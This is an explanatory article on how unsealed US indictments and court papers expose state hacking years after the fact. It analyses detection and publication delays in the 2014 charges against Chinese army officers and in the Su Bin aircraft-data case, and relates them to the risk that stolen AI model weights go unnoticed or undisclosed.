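# How US indictments reveal state hacking years later, and what the delays suggest about stolen AI model weights

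## What is an unsealed indictment, and how does it expose an intrusion?

A state intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network by, or on behalf of, a government. In the United States, much of the public detail about such intrusions comes from criminal charges, in which federal prosecutors describe who broke in, when, and what they took. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted at least 24 sets of charges since 2014, against 93 foreign nationals, over hacking or online influence work with a stated or likely link to a foreign state. Charges can come years after the intrusion, as with one indictment made public in 2018 that concerned activity from 2011 to 2015.

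An indictment is a formal criminal accusation issued by a grand jury, a panel of citizens. A court can seal an indictment to keep it secret and later unseal it to make it public. The public therefore reads an unsealed indictment some time after the grand jury issued it, and longer after the events it describes.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so a foreign state could steal a developer's weights without the developer noticing, or the developer could notice and tell nobody. Indictments charging the theft of other companies' files provide dated evidence of how long such thefts have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

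### The papers and who writes them

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires federal prosecutors to get a grand jury's consent before they can try anyone for a serious crime. Under Rule 6 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), a grand jury has 16 to 23 members, at least 12 of whom must agree to indict. The jurors meet in private, without a judge. The prosecutor arranges the witnesses, advises the jurors on the law and drafts most of the indictments, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Federal Grand Jury* (2025). The suspect has no right to attend or to offer evidence in defence. The jurors decide only whether there is probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the crime, not whether the suspect is guilty.

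An indictment is one side's account. Under the Justice Department's manual, which the law professor Chimène Keitner cites in *Attribution by Indictment* (2019), prosecutors should bring charges only if they believe that admissible evidence will probably secure a conviction. The indictment is still an allegation until the defendant pleads guilty or is convicted at trial, and few cases in this field get that far. Hinck and Maurer found that only 6% of the people in their data had been arrested. The Chinese government denies the conduct that US prosecutors attribute to it, but Keitner points out that it does not argue that such hacking would be lawful.

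A criminal complaint is a quicker way to start a case. It is a charge made by a sworn statement to a judge, usually with an affidavit in which an investigator (most often an FBI agent) sets out the evidence under oath. If those papers establish probable cause, the judge must issue an arrest warrant or a summons. *Proceedings in Federal Criminal Cases* (Barnum and Bush, 2025) explains that a case investigators have built at their own pace generally begins with an indictment, while a complaint is used when officers have to make an arrest first. An indictment must normally follow within 30 days of the arrest. Affidavits also support applications to search premises or seize property.

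An affidavit is likely to be more useful than an indictment for dating a theft. An agent writes an affidavit to persuade a judge, so it has to contain evidence, whereas an indictment can be legally valid with almost none.

### Sealing and unsealing

Indictments are ordinarily public, but under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 6(e)(4), the magistrate judge who receives one may order it kept secret "until the defendant is in custody or has been released pending trial." While the order lasts, nobody may disclose that the indictment exists, except as needed to issue or carry out a warrant or summons. The purpose is usually to avoid warning the defendant. Federal Tax Crimes' *Sealed Indictments* (2012), a legal blog's primer that quotes the Federal Judicial Center, says some districts initially seal every indictment. The American Bar Association's *Secret Indictments* (2016) calls the practice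 "unusual, but not rare" and says the decision is entirely the judge's.

The rule sets no deadline for the event that ends the secrecy. That matters little for a suspect in Ohio whom agents can arrest next week, but for a foreign army officer who never travels, the event may never happen. According to Hinck and Maurer, prosecutors then have to choose between keeping the charge sealed in the hope of an arrest and publishing it for the effect that would have. Delay need not ruin the case, because an indictment filed within the limitation period still counts as timely while it is under seal. Since nobody may reveal that a sealed indictment exists, outsiders cannot count how many are still waiting.

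### Why prosecutors write more than they must

An indictment legally needs little detail and can be just a few pages long. Rule 7(c)(1) requires "a plain, concise and definite written statement of the essential facts". The Department of Justice's *Elements of the Offense*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that an indictment need only tell the accused enough to prepare a defence and to resist a second prosecution for the same offence.

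Some hacking indictments include little more than the minimum detail. *The Thin Indictment against Behzad Mesri* (emptywheel, 2017), a blog post about the charges over the theft of unreleased television shows from HBO, found a list of the stolen shows and a rough timeline in the indictment, but nothing to indicate that investigators knew which accounts the hacker had used. Prosecutors had no reason to present that evidence, so the blog did not conclude that it was missing.

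In many state cases, prosecutors have reasons to disclose more than the minimum. Lawyers call a charge that goes well beyond the minimum a speaking indictment, and Hinck and Maurer use the term for cases in which an arrest is unlikely, so most of the effect has to come from the disclosure itself. Detail can make an accusation more credible. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in a short public statement, many outsiders doubted it. The 2018 criminal complaint ran to more than 170 pages, and Keitner thinks it settled the matter. Detail also shows other hackers how much US investigators can see, gives network defenders something to look for, and gives sanctions a factual basis. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Adam Hickey of the National Security Division Delivers Remarks*, Adam Hickey (2018) presented the department's case as one of accountability, arguing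 that without a detailed accusation that the government is ready to defend in court, private companies would have to accuse foreign states on their own.

Prosecutors also have reasons to withhold details. A precise account of a hacker's messages can reveal how US agencies obtained them, and some intelligence is inadmissible in court anyway. An indictment therefore includes only some of what investigators know. If it gives no date for a particular theft, investigators may not know the date, or prosecutors may have chosen to leave it out, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

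The same goes for the victim's name. Hinck and Maurer's list of cases has Westinghouse and U.S. Steel in one row and "3 unnamed U.S. companies" in another, with no explanation of the difference. The legal minimum probably doesn't explain it, since "Company A", with a description and some dates, can be enough to tell the accused which episode the charge concerns. Incentives may explain more, although this is inference. Hickey said these cases depend on victims cooperating, and he urged companies to report intrusions. A company that fears publicity will report more readily if it expects to stay anonymous. But Hinck and Maurer observe that firms often find it helpful to disclose that a foreign state was behind a breach, because attention then shifts from their own security to what the government can do to protect them.

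### Who did not know

"Nobody knew about the theft for years" can describe three quite different situations.

The theft may be undetected, with neither the victim nor any government aware of it. It may be undisclosed, known to the victim or the FBI but not to the public. Or the victim may be unnamed. In that case, the public has read about the hacking campaign, perhaps in a security company's report or in an indictment that uses labels such as "Company A", but cannot tell that this firm was one of the targets.

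An indictment normally discloses an intrusion that had been kept from the public, identifies a victim that had been anonymous, or does both. Hickey recalled a time when "attribution was whispered in classified channels alone"; charges make it public. They cannot expose an undetected theft in the same way, because somebody has to notice a crime before a grand jury can hear evidence of it. But the investigation behind a charge can uncover one. Agents who seize a hacker's server may find files from a company that didn't know it had lost them, and if prosecutors later describe the episode, readers learn how long the company was unaware. Because these are still thefts that somebody eventually found, charges contain almost no direct evidence about the ones that nobody has found.

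A ten-year gap between a theft and an indictment might mean that the victim noticed nothing for nine years, or that it noticed within a week and the case took the rest of the decade. Slow detection would be alarming news for an AI developer trying to guard its weights, while a slow case would mainly show how late the public learns of such thefts.

### Six dates and four lags

To keep these situations apart, it helps to record six dates for each case: the intruders' first entry into the network, the particular theft, detection, the filing of the charge, its unsealing, and the public naming of the victim. Each of the four delays that matter is the time between two of these dates.

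Northmere is an invented company that makes turbines. Hackers enter its network in March 2015 and copy the designs for a new blade in June 2016. In September 2016 an engineer spots the hackers' traffic and calls the FBI. A grand jury indicts two foreign officers under seal in May 2019. The court unseals the indictment in March 2020, and the public reads that the officers stole blade designs from "Company A". In June 2021 a newspaper works out that Company A is Northmere, and the company confirms it.

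| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | Northmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | first entry | the victim or a government notices | 18 months |
| Publication lag | the particular theft | the public can learn of that theft | 45 months |
| Seal time | filing of the charge | unsealing | 10 months |
| Naming lag | the particular theft | the victim's name is public | 60 months |

The four figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but the publication lag can be split into three consecutive periods. For the first 3 of the 45 months after the blade designs were taken, nobody at Northmere or in government knew. For the next 32, the company and the FBI knew and investigators were at work. For the last 10, the indictment was sealed. A headline could accurately say the theft "stayed hidden for almost four years", although the intruders went unnoticed for only three months after taking the designs.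 The detection lag is 18 months because it is counted from their first entry, 15 months before the theft.

The detection lag ends when either the victim or a government first notices the intrusion. If the FBI had seen the traffic in May 2016 but not warned Northmere until September, the lag would be 14 months, even though the company was unaware of the intrusion for 18.

Publication lag is measured separately for each theft, and one intrusion can involve dozens. Suppose the hackers also took files in April 2015 and August 2016. Those thefts would be 59 and 43 months old on the day of unsealing. If prosecutors had given only the range "from April 2015 to August 2016", we would know only that the publication lag for the blade designs was between 43 and 59 months. Counting from the start of a campaign always gives the longest possible lag, which will often be wrong for a particular theft.

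The wait can end before the indictment is unsealed. If a newspaper had reported in 2018 that hackers had stolen Northmere's blade designs, the publication lag and the naming lag would both have ended then, and the indictment would only have added detail. A security company's report that year on the hacking group's methods would not have ended either lag if it didn't mention the blade designs.

Of the six dates, filing and unsealing are usually the easiest to find because courts record them. The detection date is harder to find. Hinck and Maurer's table lists the filing date, the unsealing date and the period of activity for the charges they collected, but not the date when anyone noticed the activity.

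## What did the 2014 charges against Chinese army officers reveal?

On 19 May 2014 the U.S. District Court for Western Pennsylvania, in Pittsburgh, unsealed an indictment of five Chinese army officers. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), has 31 counts and covers conduct from 2006 to April 2014. Attorney General Eric Holder called these the first charges against known state actors for hacking US commercial targets (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*).

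The defendants are Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. Prosecutors say all five worked for Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit of the People's Liberation Army in Shanghai. They accuse Wang, Sun and Wen of hacking, and Huang and Gu of managing the internet domains the hackers used.

China denied the charges. TribLIVE's *Cybercrime case names U.S. Steel, Westinghouse, Alcoa as victims* quoted embassy spokesman Geng Shuang calling the accusation "purely ungrounded and absurd" and saying the indictment rested on "fabricated facts". He accused the United States of hacking and wiretapping Chinese institutions. China also suspended a working group on hacking that the two governments had announced a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that arrests were unlikely because China would not hand over its citizens, and the two countries have no extradition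 treaty. No court has tried any of the five, so the prosecutors' account remains unproven. Holder said the charges would expose such officers. WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* (2019) reported that the hacking had not stopped.

### Six victims with business in China

According to the indictment, the hackers often began with spearphishing, sending an email that seems to come from a colleague or other trusted person. A link or attachment in the email installs malicious software that gives the hackers a hidden way back into the computer. The software then sends a short signal, called a beacon, to a machine the hackers control. The officers allegedly hid their location by working through hacked computers in the United States. At one domain provider, they switched their domains on when the Shanghai working day began, and off at lunchtime,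 in the evening and at weekends.

Westinghouse designs nuclear power plants. In 2007 it contracted with a Chinese state-owned company to build four AP1000 reactors in China. The contract limited what the Chinese company could do with the technology, and the two sides kept negotiating over further transfers for years. On 6 May 2010, prosecutors say, Sun copied specifications for the plant's pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing. With these, a competitor could build a similar plant without paying for that part of the design work. Sun also took network credentials that would make it easier to return.

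He allegedly went back on 30 December 2010 and on 3 and 5 January 2011, and each time took emails from six employees' accounts. Westinghouse was negotiating a deal for more reactors, which it hoped to reach before a Chinese state visit to Washington that January, and some of the emails discussed its strategy. Prosecutors say at least 1.4 gigabytes of data was stolen between 2010 and 2012, so some of it was probably stolen after the last theft they date.

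SolarWorld, the US arm of a German solar panel maker, was leading a trade case that accused Chinese manufacturers of selling below cost. Wen allegedly broke into its computers on 3 May 2012, about two weeks before a ruling in that case. He and an accomplice allegedly broke in at least 12 more times between 9 May and 26 September. They took thousands of emails and files from at least seven employees, including cash-flow spreadsheets, production costs and lawyers' advice on the trade case. Some files also described the production line in enough detail to help a competitor copy it.

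US Steel was also fighting trade cases over imported steel pipe. On 8 February 2010 Sun allegedly sent about 20 employees an email that appeared to come from their chief executive, and some of them clicked on the link in it. More emails followed that month. On 26 February Wang got into at least one computer and copied the names and descriptions of more than 1,700 others, including servers that controlled entry to the company's buildings. The list contained nothing about how to make steel, but it was useful for planning a theft, and Wang then looked for weak points in the machines on it.

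Allegheny Technologies, a maker of specialty metals, had a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company and was also its opponent in a trade dispute. The venture's board met in Shanghai on 12 April 2012. Prosecutors say that the next day Wen stole the usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 Allegheny employees, nearly the whole workforce. They also say that on the day of the meeting he ran a program to check on Allegheny computers that the hackers already controlled. The hackers must therefore have first broken in earlier, on a date the indictment does not give.

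The United Steelworkers union campaigned against Chinese trade practices. Wen allegedly took emails from six senior staff on 31 January 2012, the day the union called for action over car parts, and again on 7 March, two days after it urged Congress to allow new import duties. The second batch included a decision on tariffs that the union had not yet announced. Prosecutors allege at least four such thefts between 2010 and 2012 but give dates for only these two.

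Alcoa, the aluminium company, announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm in February 2008 to buy a stake in a foreign mining company. Roughly three weeks later, Sun allegedly emailed about 19 senior employees, posing as a member of Alcoa's board. Almost all the emails carried malicious software disguised as an agenda for the shareholders' meeting. In June, people prosecutors could not identify took 2,907 emails and 863 attachments, including managers' discussions of the purchase.

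The thefts line up closely with deals and disputes, but prosecutors' choice of victims may explain part of the pattern. Lincoln Daily News reported that all six victims had filed trade claims against Chinese rivals, which helped officials connect the hacking with commerce. *SolarWorld calls for US probe of alleged Chinese spy attack* (pv magazine, 2014) put the number with trade cases at four. Either way, prosecutors looking for a case about commercial advantage had good reason to pick organisations like these.

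### How old the thefts were

The table lists the alleged thefts, oldest first, and gives the publication lag for each in completed months up to 19 May 2014.

| Victim | Date of theft | What the hackers took | Publication lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | June 2008 | emails and attachments | 70–71 |
| US Steel | 26 February 2010 | list of computers | 50 |
| Westinghouse | 6 May 2010 | plant designs, credentials | 48 |
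| Westinghouse | 30 December 2010 to 5 January 2011 | emails | 40 |
| United Steelworkers | 31 January 2012 | emails | 27 |
| United Steelworkers | 7 March 2012 | emails | 26 |
| Allegheny Technologies | 13 April 2012 | usernames and passwords | 25 |
| SolarWorld | 3 May to 26 September 2012 | emails, business and production files | 19–24 |

The oldest theft the indictment dates is Alcoa's, just under six years before the charges. Nothing in the indictment supports the idea that some thefts stayed hidden for eight years, despite the phrase "conduct from 2006 to 2014." The acts it dates to 2006 are preparations, such as opening an email account and passing hacking tools between officers. The union's undated losses could be as old as January 2010, up to 52 months before the charges.

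The Westinghouse file is the best comparison for stolen model weights because it contained technology that a competitor could use. It is also the only item that prosecutors charged as a stolen trade secret, in one count of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft. The theft became public four years later. SolarWorld's production files are nearly as good a comparison, but no count gives a date for a theft from SolarWorld, and the company appears only in the general conspiracy charge. Alcoa also appears only in that charge, possibly because its emails were stolen more than five years before the indictment, and the usual limitation period for federal crimes is five years.

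Sealing caused very little of the delay. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 1 May 2014, and the court unsealed it 18 days later. The indictment names all six victims, so the time from each theft to the public naming of its victim was the same as the time from the theft to the indictment's publication.

### What Mandiant had already published

The public had known about the hacking unit for 15 months by then. In February 2013 the US security company Mandiant published *APT1*, a report on a group it had traced to Unit 61398 and the area around the unit's Shanghai headquarters. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, security researchers' term for a skilled, long-running hacking group. Mandiant found 141 victims in 20 industries, going back to 2006. The hackers had kept access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days, and in one case for four years and ten months. Mandiant also profiled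 three of the hackers by their online handles, including UglyGorilla, who prosecutors later said was Wang.

Mandiant's 2013 report did not name the victims. Readers could learn that a Chinese army unit was stealing from US companies on a large scale, but not that Westinghouse had lost its pipe designs or that someone had read the steelworkers' email. The report therefore did not end the publication lag or the naming lag for any theft in the table. The indictment added the officers' names and photographs, the victims' names and the dates.

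Mandiant's report gives figures for how long the hackers stayed inside a network, which come closer to showing how long detection took than anything prosecutors published. They are an imperfect measure because a victim may notice hackers well before it manages to shut them out.

The hackers may have read the report too. Prosecutors say the registration details of several of the group's domains were changed on or about 20 February 2013, within two days of the report's publication, but they do not connect the two events.

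### Who knew before the public did

SolarWorld is the only victim whose wait can be divided into stages with some confidence. NBC Los Angeles' *China Cyber Espionage Charges Tied to Solar Company With SoCal Office* (2014) reported that the FBI told the company about a federal investigation in the summer of 2012. *SolarWorld learns what it's like to be targeted by China* (2014), by local business columnist Henry Dubroff, reported that SolarWorld began tightening its security that July, finished in September, and had no more breaches afterwards. Dubroff presented this as his own reading of sources and court papers, but it fits the indictment, which lists the last SolarWorld intrusion on 26 September.

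If Dubroff is right, SolarWorld was unaware of the hacking for at most three months after the first dated break-in, and knew about it for the remaining 21 or so months before the unsealing. The company learned of the theft from the FBI, and the hackers kept stealing for weeks after that warning while it was still fixing its systems. NBC Los Angeles noted that officials had not disclosed how anyone first discovered the hacking.

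The evidence for the other five is weaker. An Alcoa spokeswoman told TribLIVE that the incident "occurred several years ago" and that, to the company's knowledge, it had compromised nothing material, which suggests that Alcoa had looked into it before the charges. A Westinghouse spokeswoman said the company had only just learned about the allegations and needed time to review the indictment. Westinghouse may not have known about the thefts, or it may only have been unaware of the charges. The union's computers kept sending beacons to the hackers almost every day until at least January 2013, ten months after the last dated theft, so nobody had fully removed the intrusion by then, whether or not anyone at the union had noticed it.

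The US government could follow some of the thefts as they happened, well before the public heard of them. David Hickton, who led the case as US attorney in Pittsburgh, described the investigation in *Chinese Hacking Steals Billions; U.S. Businesses Turn A Blind Eye* (Sullivan and Schuknecht, 2019). He said that when he took office in 2010, companies flooded him with calls because they suspected that China was inside their systems. He said his investigators were later able to watch the officers break into US networks, stop for an hour at lunchtime in China, and start again. He didn't say which victims they watched or in which year, so we can't tell from his account when any particular theft was detected.

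Hickton then needed victims who would let him use their names. At first, he said, every company refused because each had too much money at stake in China. He eventually persuaded five companies and the union, mostly because he had grown up in Pittsburgh and gone to school with many of their managers. He said he could have included hundreds or even thousands more, and five years later he still would not name most of the companies he had approached. On the day of the unsealing, FBI director James Comey also referred to "many more victims" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

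Hickton was recalling his own case years later, and the companies that refused have not given their side. If he is right, the public knows about these six thefts partly because some of the people involved had gone to school together. His account also supports the idea that incentives, more than legal requirements, determine whether an indictment names a victim.

### What the companies told investors

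The companies were reluctant partly because of their shareholders. Hickton told Sullivan and Schuknecht that prosecutors could not ask for patriotism "at the expense of engendering a shareholder case". Insurance Journal's *Chinese Hacking Raises Cyber Attack Disclosure Issue for Companies* (2014) found that none of the three victims with US-listed shares (Alcoa, Allegheny and US Steel) had reported the thefts to investors.

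US securities rules require companies to disclose material information, which roughly means information that would affect an investor's willingness to own the shares. Alcoa and Allegheny said the thefts were not material. Alcoa also pointed to its annual filing for 2013, which acknowledged past breaches "in which information was taken". But the filing did not mention Chinese hackers, and readers could not have identified the 2008 theft from it. US Steel declined to comment.

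Jacob Olcott, a security consultant who had led a Senate review of the subject, took the opposite view. He argued that trade secrets make up much of a company's value, so shareholders should know if the company isn't protecting those secrets. He also wanted evidence that the companies had made a thorough, documented assessment before deciding that the damage was immaterial. One securities lawyer told Insurance Journal that no rule explicitly required companies to disclose a hack, and another called the law a grey area that would stay grey until regulators took action against someone prominent. Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2011 had said that a theft of intellectual property could be material, but the Alcoa and US Steel thefts happened before then.

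The theft from Allegheny came six months after the guidance, and the company's position is harder to judge. The damage from stealing 7,000 employees' passwords depends on what the hackers did with them, and prosecutors describe continued access in May 2012 but no later theft. The company may have checked and found nothing, or it may have been unable to tell. Investors could not find out which, because they did not know about the theft.

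### The steel research that was not in the indictment

Two victims, starting with SolarWorld, later cited the hacking in trade disputes. On 1 July 2014, six weeks after the indictment was unsealed, SolarWorld sent the Commerce Department a 10-page request to investigate the spying, according to pv magazine. The stolen papers had included confidential submissions to that department. Reuters' *SolarWorld seeks probe into claims of Chinese cyber-spying* (2014) reported that the company considered the theft directly relevant to its trade case, part of which was still open.

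US Steel's complaint is more revealing. In April 2016 the company asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block unfairly traded imports, to keep out carbon and alloy steel from China, partly because of an alleged theft of technology. *USS Complaint Says Chinese Stole Secrets and Should be Banned* (Williams, 2016) reports the company's claim that in January 2011 hackers took over a senior researcher's computer, used it to get into the company network, and copied several gigabytes of research on high-strength steels that carmakers use to make vehicles lighter. The files covered the chemistry of the steel, the temperatures and times for heating and cooling it, and the layout of the planned production line.

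The indictment includes none of this. All its dated acts against US Steel took place in February or early March 2010, and the theft prosecutors describe is of the list of computers. US Steel described the 2011 attack as separate from the earlier intrusion but similar to it. Nobody has said why the indictment omits the 2011 attack. Prosecutors may have been unable to tie it to these five officers, or the company may not have wanted to publicise it in 2014.

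US Steel's complaint never produced a finding on whether the theft had happened. In May 2016, the commission opened an investigation into 40 Chinese steelmakers and distributors, including the state-owned Baosteel, but stressed that it had not ruled on the merits (Lawder and Lian, 2016, *U.S. panel launches trade secret theft probe into China steel*). US Steel based its case partly on internet addresses that it linked to Chinese hackers and partly on timing. It had spent more than ten years developing the steels, and Baosteel was selling its own version by 2013. But US Steel also said that Chinese producers were already working on such steels in 2010, so the timing alone cannot show whether the theft happened.

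In February 2017, US Steel withdrew the hacking claim but kept the right to bring it again. The company complained that the law was out of date and left corporate victims of state hacking with an "unbearable burden", in a statement printed in full in SteelOrbis' *US steel withdraws Section 337 complaint with US ITC* (2017). The commission closed the rest of the case in April 2018 without granting any relief, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Determination to Terminate the Investigation in Its Entirety* (2018). *U.S Steel Section 337 Investigation Officially Closed* (Williams, 2018) reports that US Steel did not plan to appeal.

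If the theft happened as US Steel described it, its publication lag was about 63 months, longer than for the Westinghouse designs. The lag ended when US Steel itself filed a trade complaint, 23 months after the indictment. Until then, anyone who read the indictment would have thought that hackers had taken little more from US Steel than a list of its computers.

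## What did the Su Bin case reveal about stolen aircraft data?

Unlike the five army officers, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, could be arrested because he had a home in Canada. Police there arrested him less than six weeks after the officers' indictment became public. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China to break into US defence contractors' computers and export military data illegally, so part of this account is proven. The court papers quote the emails and reports the three exchanged, so readers can compare what the thieves claimed to have stolen with what the government could confirm.

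### How the thefts worked

Su owned Lode-Tech, a Beijing company that supplied equipment for aircraft wiring. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* (2016) sets out the facts he admitted and dates the start of the conspiracy to October 2008.

Su suggested targets. On 14 December 2009 he sent one of his partners an email headed "Target", with the names and positions of US executives. Three days later he sent details of four people connected with a European company. The partner, a hacker not named in the agreement, broke into companies' computers and sent Su lists of the files he could reach. Su told him which ones to steal. After the hacker copied them, Su translated some into Chinese, and all three conspirators wrote reports on what the data was worth.

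The C-17, a Boeing military transport plane, is the best documented example. On 21 January 2010 the hacker sent Su several lists of C-17 files, one of them 1,381 pages, and asked which files were important. Four or five days later Su returned a list of 1,467 pages with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. He chose "C-17 Hangar Requirements" but skipped a draft "C-17 Demilitarization Plan", according to cyberinfocts' *U.S. Accuses Chinese Executive of Hacking to Mine Military Data* (2014), a blog's copy of a Wall Street Journal article.

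Su's lawyers later argued that his role was minor because the hackers could have managed without him. Prosecutors answered in the *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) that his choices had saved the hacker from downloading and examining unneeded files. Copying fewer files may also have given Boeing's security staff less to notice, though prosecutors did not argue this.

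The hackers were also careful about how they moved the data to China. They used servers in countries such as South Korea and Singapore, kept premises in Hong Kong and Macau, and had the data carried into China in person, according to the FBI's account as summarised by the security researcher Jeffrey Carr (2014) in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*.

Selling the data was harder. When the hacker pressed him for money, Su replied that it was "not easy to sell the information", and he called one Chinese aircraft maker "too stingy". He admitted hoping to profit but maintained that he never earned anything.

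### From complaint to sentence

The criminal complaint is dated 27 June 2014, according to a caption in *Cyber espionage and the Chinese government* by the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, which worked on the case with the FBI. An affidavit by FBI agent Noel Neeman set out the evidence. Canadian police arrested Su on 28 June. The court in Los Angeles unsealed the complaint on 10 July, the Associated Press reported in *Chinese man accused of hacking into US computers* (2014).

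The seal time was therefore only 13 days, and the arrest determined when it ended.

A grand jury indicted him that August. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Grand Jury Indicts Chinese National In Computer Hacking Scheme* lists five counts: three for unauthorised access to computers, one for conspiring to export defence articles and one for conspiring to steal trade secrets. At least one more indictment followed. In February 2016 Su agreed to go to the United States without fighting extradition, and on 23 March he pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiracy. In return, prosecutors dropped the other charges, including trade secret theft.

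Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison, and Su's lawyers asked for 30. On 13 July 2016, Judge Christina Snyder sentenced him to 46 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, says the conspiracy ran until March 2014, while the plea agreement says it continued until May. Neither document explains the difference or describes a theft that late. The last dated act in the plea agreement is an email from May 2012.

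### How much the hackers took

The best-known figures in the case come from the hackers. Softpedia, a technology news site, quoted a document found in the investigation in which the hackers claimed 65 gigabytes of C-17 data, in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. It also gave the aircraft's development cost as $3.4 billion. Another news story, copied by cyberinfocts (2014), described an August 2012 email from one hacker to the other about a year-long operation against Boeing that had cost 439,000, probably dollars. That story gave the amount of stolen data as 85 gigabytes.

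Others soon repeated these claims without attributing them to the hackers. The Washington Times (2014) reported the 630,000 files as something the FBI believed. *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, from the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (AFOSI), later stated the number as fact. But when prosecutors had to justify a sentence in 2016, the Justice Department's reply mentioned only "the 85,000 files" that the hacker "claimed they stole". Someone may have confused files with folders, or the hackers may have given different numbers in different reports. The total of 65 gigabytes is plausible for either count, since a mixture of scans, drawings and text could average about 100 kilobytes per file, as the larger count implies, or 765, as the smaller one does.

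The government did confirm that the hackers had been inside Boeing's network. Neeman compared a C-17 file list from the January 2010 emails with Boeing's computers and found that it matched "in extensive detail", as The Washington Times quoted him. He concluded that the data had come directly from Boeing. The match is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show how many of the listed files the hackers copied.

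For sentencing, prosecutors relied on seven C-17 technical orders, the Air Force's manuals for the aircraft. The State Department confirmed that one of them, a flight manual for the mission computer, contained data that could not be exported without a licence. An Air Force colonel estimated that the seven had cost $1,875,020 to produce, or at least $1,527,200 using 2010 figures. A defence expert who had not seen the manuals estimated $742,177.50. These figures are a poor guide to the value of the whole theft. The sentencing rules set a threshold at $1.5 million, and prosecutors had promised in the plea agreement not to argue for more than $2 million.

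The evidence on the two fighter jets concerns particular documents. The hackers claimed to have 220 megabytes of data on the F-22, but the government could show only a set of photographs of a computer screen, which one of them emailed to Su on 4 April 2010. The screen displayed a training presentation about the launcher that pushes missiles out of the aircraft's internal bay. Nicolas DeSimini, the engineer who had led work on the launcher, wrote the presentation, which ran to more than 140 pages. He told the court that someone could use its contents to reverse-engineer much of the design.

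The main F-35 item was a flight test plan. On 23 March 2012, Su edited a version partly translated into Chinese, and he sent it to the hacker on 3 May. John Korstian, who had been responsible for the original at Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, said it had taken 59,959 hours of work. In emails quoted in Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016), Su promised that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels".

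Korstian also noticed that Su's copy differed slightly from the document he had finished in August 2001. The English text was the same, but the copy had a different logo and export number and included pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist in 2001. The hackers had probably found a later version. Many companies worked on the F-35, and prosecutors acknowledged that they did not know whose computers some of the stolen files had come from.

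### Can we believe the thieves?

The hackers had good reason to exaggerate because they were writing for people who might pay them. A report that Su edited in November 2011 included a request for support to finish collecting data on another military project. Their account of the Boeing theft also reads like a pitch. Security Affairs, a security news site, quotes them on their "painstaking labor and slow groping" and their "prodigious quantity of tools, routes and servers". The contrast between a $3.4 billion aircraft and a cheap theft would have appealed to funders.

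The hackers also said the C-17 files came from a "secret network". The government told reporters in 2014 that it had no evidence showing whether Su had taken classified information, although some of the data was export-controlled. The hackers may have been boasting, or the translated phrase may have meant only that the network was closed to outsiders.

Still, some of the hackers' claims were modest. Carr notes that in one report they said they controlled the website of a Russian-Indian missile programme but were "awaiting the opportunity" to get further inside. People inventing successes would probably have claimed more. The FBI was also able to check their claim that they had access to Boeing, and it was true. Their reports are fairly good evidence of which networks they entered and what kinds of files they found, but poor evidence of how much they took, because a bigger total sounded better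 and a customer could hardly check it.

### A story told in instalments

The public learned about the case over two years.

| Document | Public from | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| FBI affidavit | 10 July 2014 | Boeing's name, the January 2010 intrusion, the hackers' figures, the F-22 and F-35 documents |
| First indictment | August 2014 | formal charges, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets |
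| Plea agreement | March 2016 | Su's admissions, with 14 dated acts |
| Sentencing papers | mid-2016 | the army's role, the engineers' statements, the cost of the manuals |

The biggest change was in who the thieves appeared to be. In July 2014 the Wall Street Journal suggested that Su was working for himself and said it was unclear who employed the hackers. Carr described them as hackers for hire and criticised security companies for being too quick to blame governments. Anyone relying on those accounts would have doubted that a state was behind the intrusion.

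The plea agreement did not correct that impression, saying only that Su edited a report about an "identified non-U.S. entity". Richard Stiennon, an analyst quoted by TechNewsWorld, said the agreement avoided accusing China even though Su had worked with two members of its military, so their identity was no longer secret by then. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'* described the readers of the group's reports only as "the final beneficiaries".

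In July 2016 prosecutors identified the hackers as military officers and said the reports were addressed to the Second Department, the military intelligence arm of the army's General Staff. According to the sentencing announcement, the hackers were in the Chinese air force.

Su's lawyers contested this part, suggesting that he had merely opened the report that mentioned the Second Department. They pointed to a record in the file showing one second of editing. Prosecutors replied that Microsoft Word resets that record when someone saves a document under a new name. They added that Su had sent three versions, and that the department first appeared in the second, which he was the last to modify. That is strong evidence, but Su did not admit in his guilty plea that he worked for the army, and no court has tried the officers. A Chinese embassy spokesman said in 2014 that he was not aware of the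 case, and that China had urged the United States to take a "constructive approach" to the issue.

The sentencing papers also identified the owner of the F-22 presentation as EDO, a supplier. The 2014 affidavit had not named the owner, and Carr had guessed Lockheed Martin, a much more famous company, from the wording of the confidentiality markings, which EDO's staff had added. The hackers may still have copied the presentation from another contractor's computer.

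### How long the thefts took to become public

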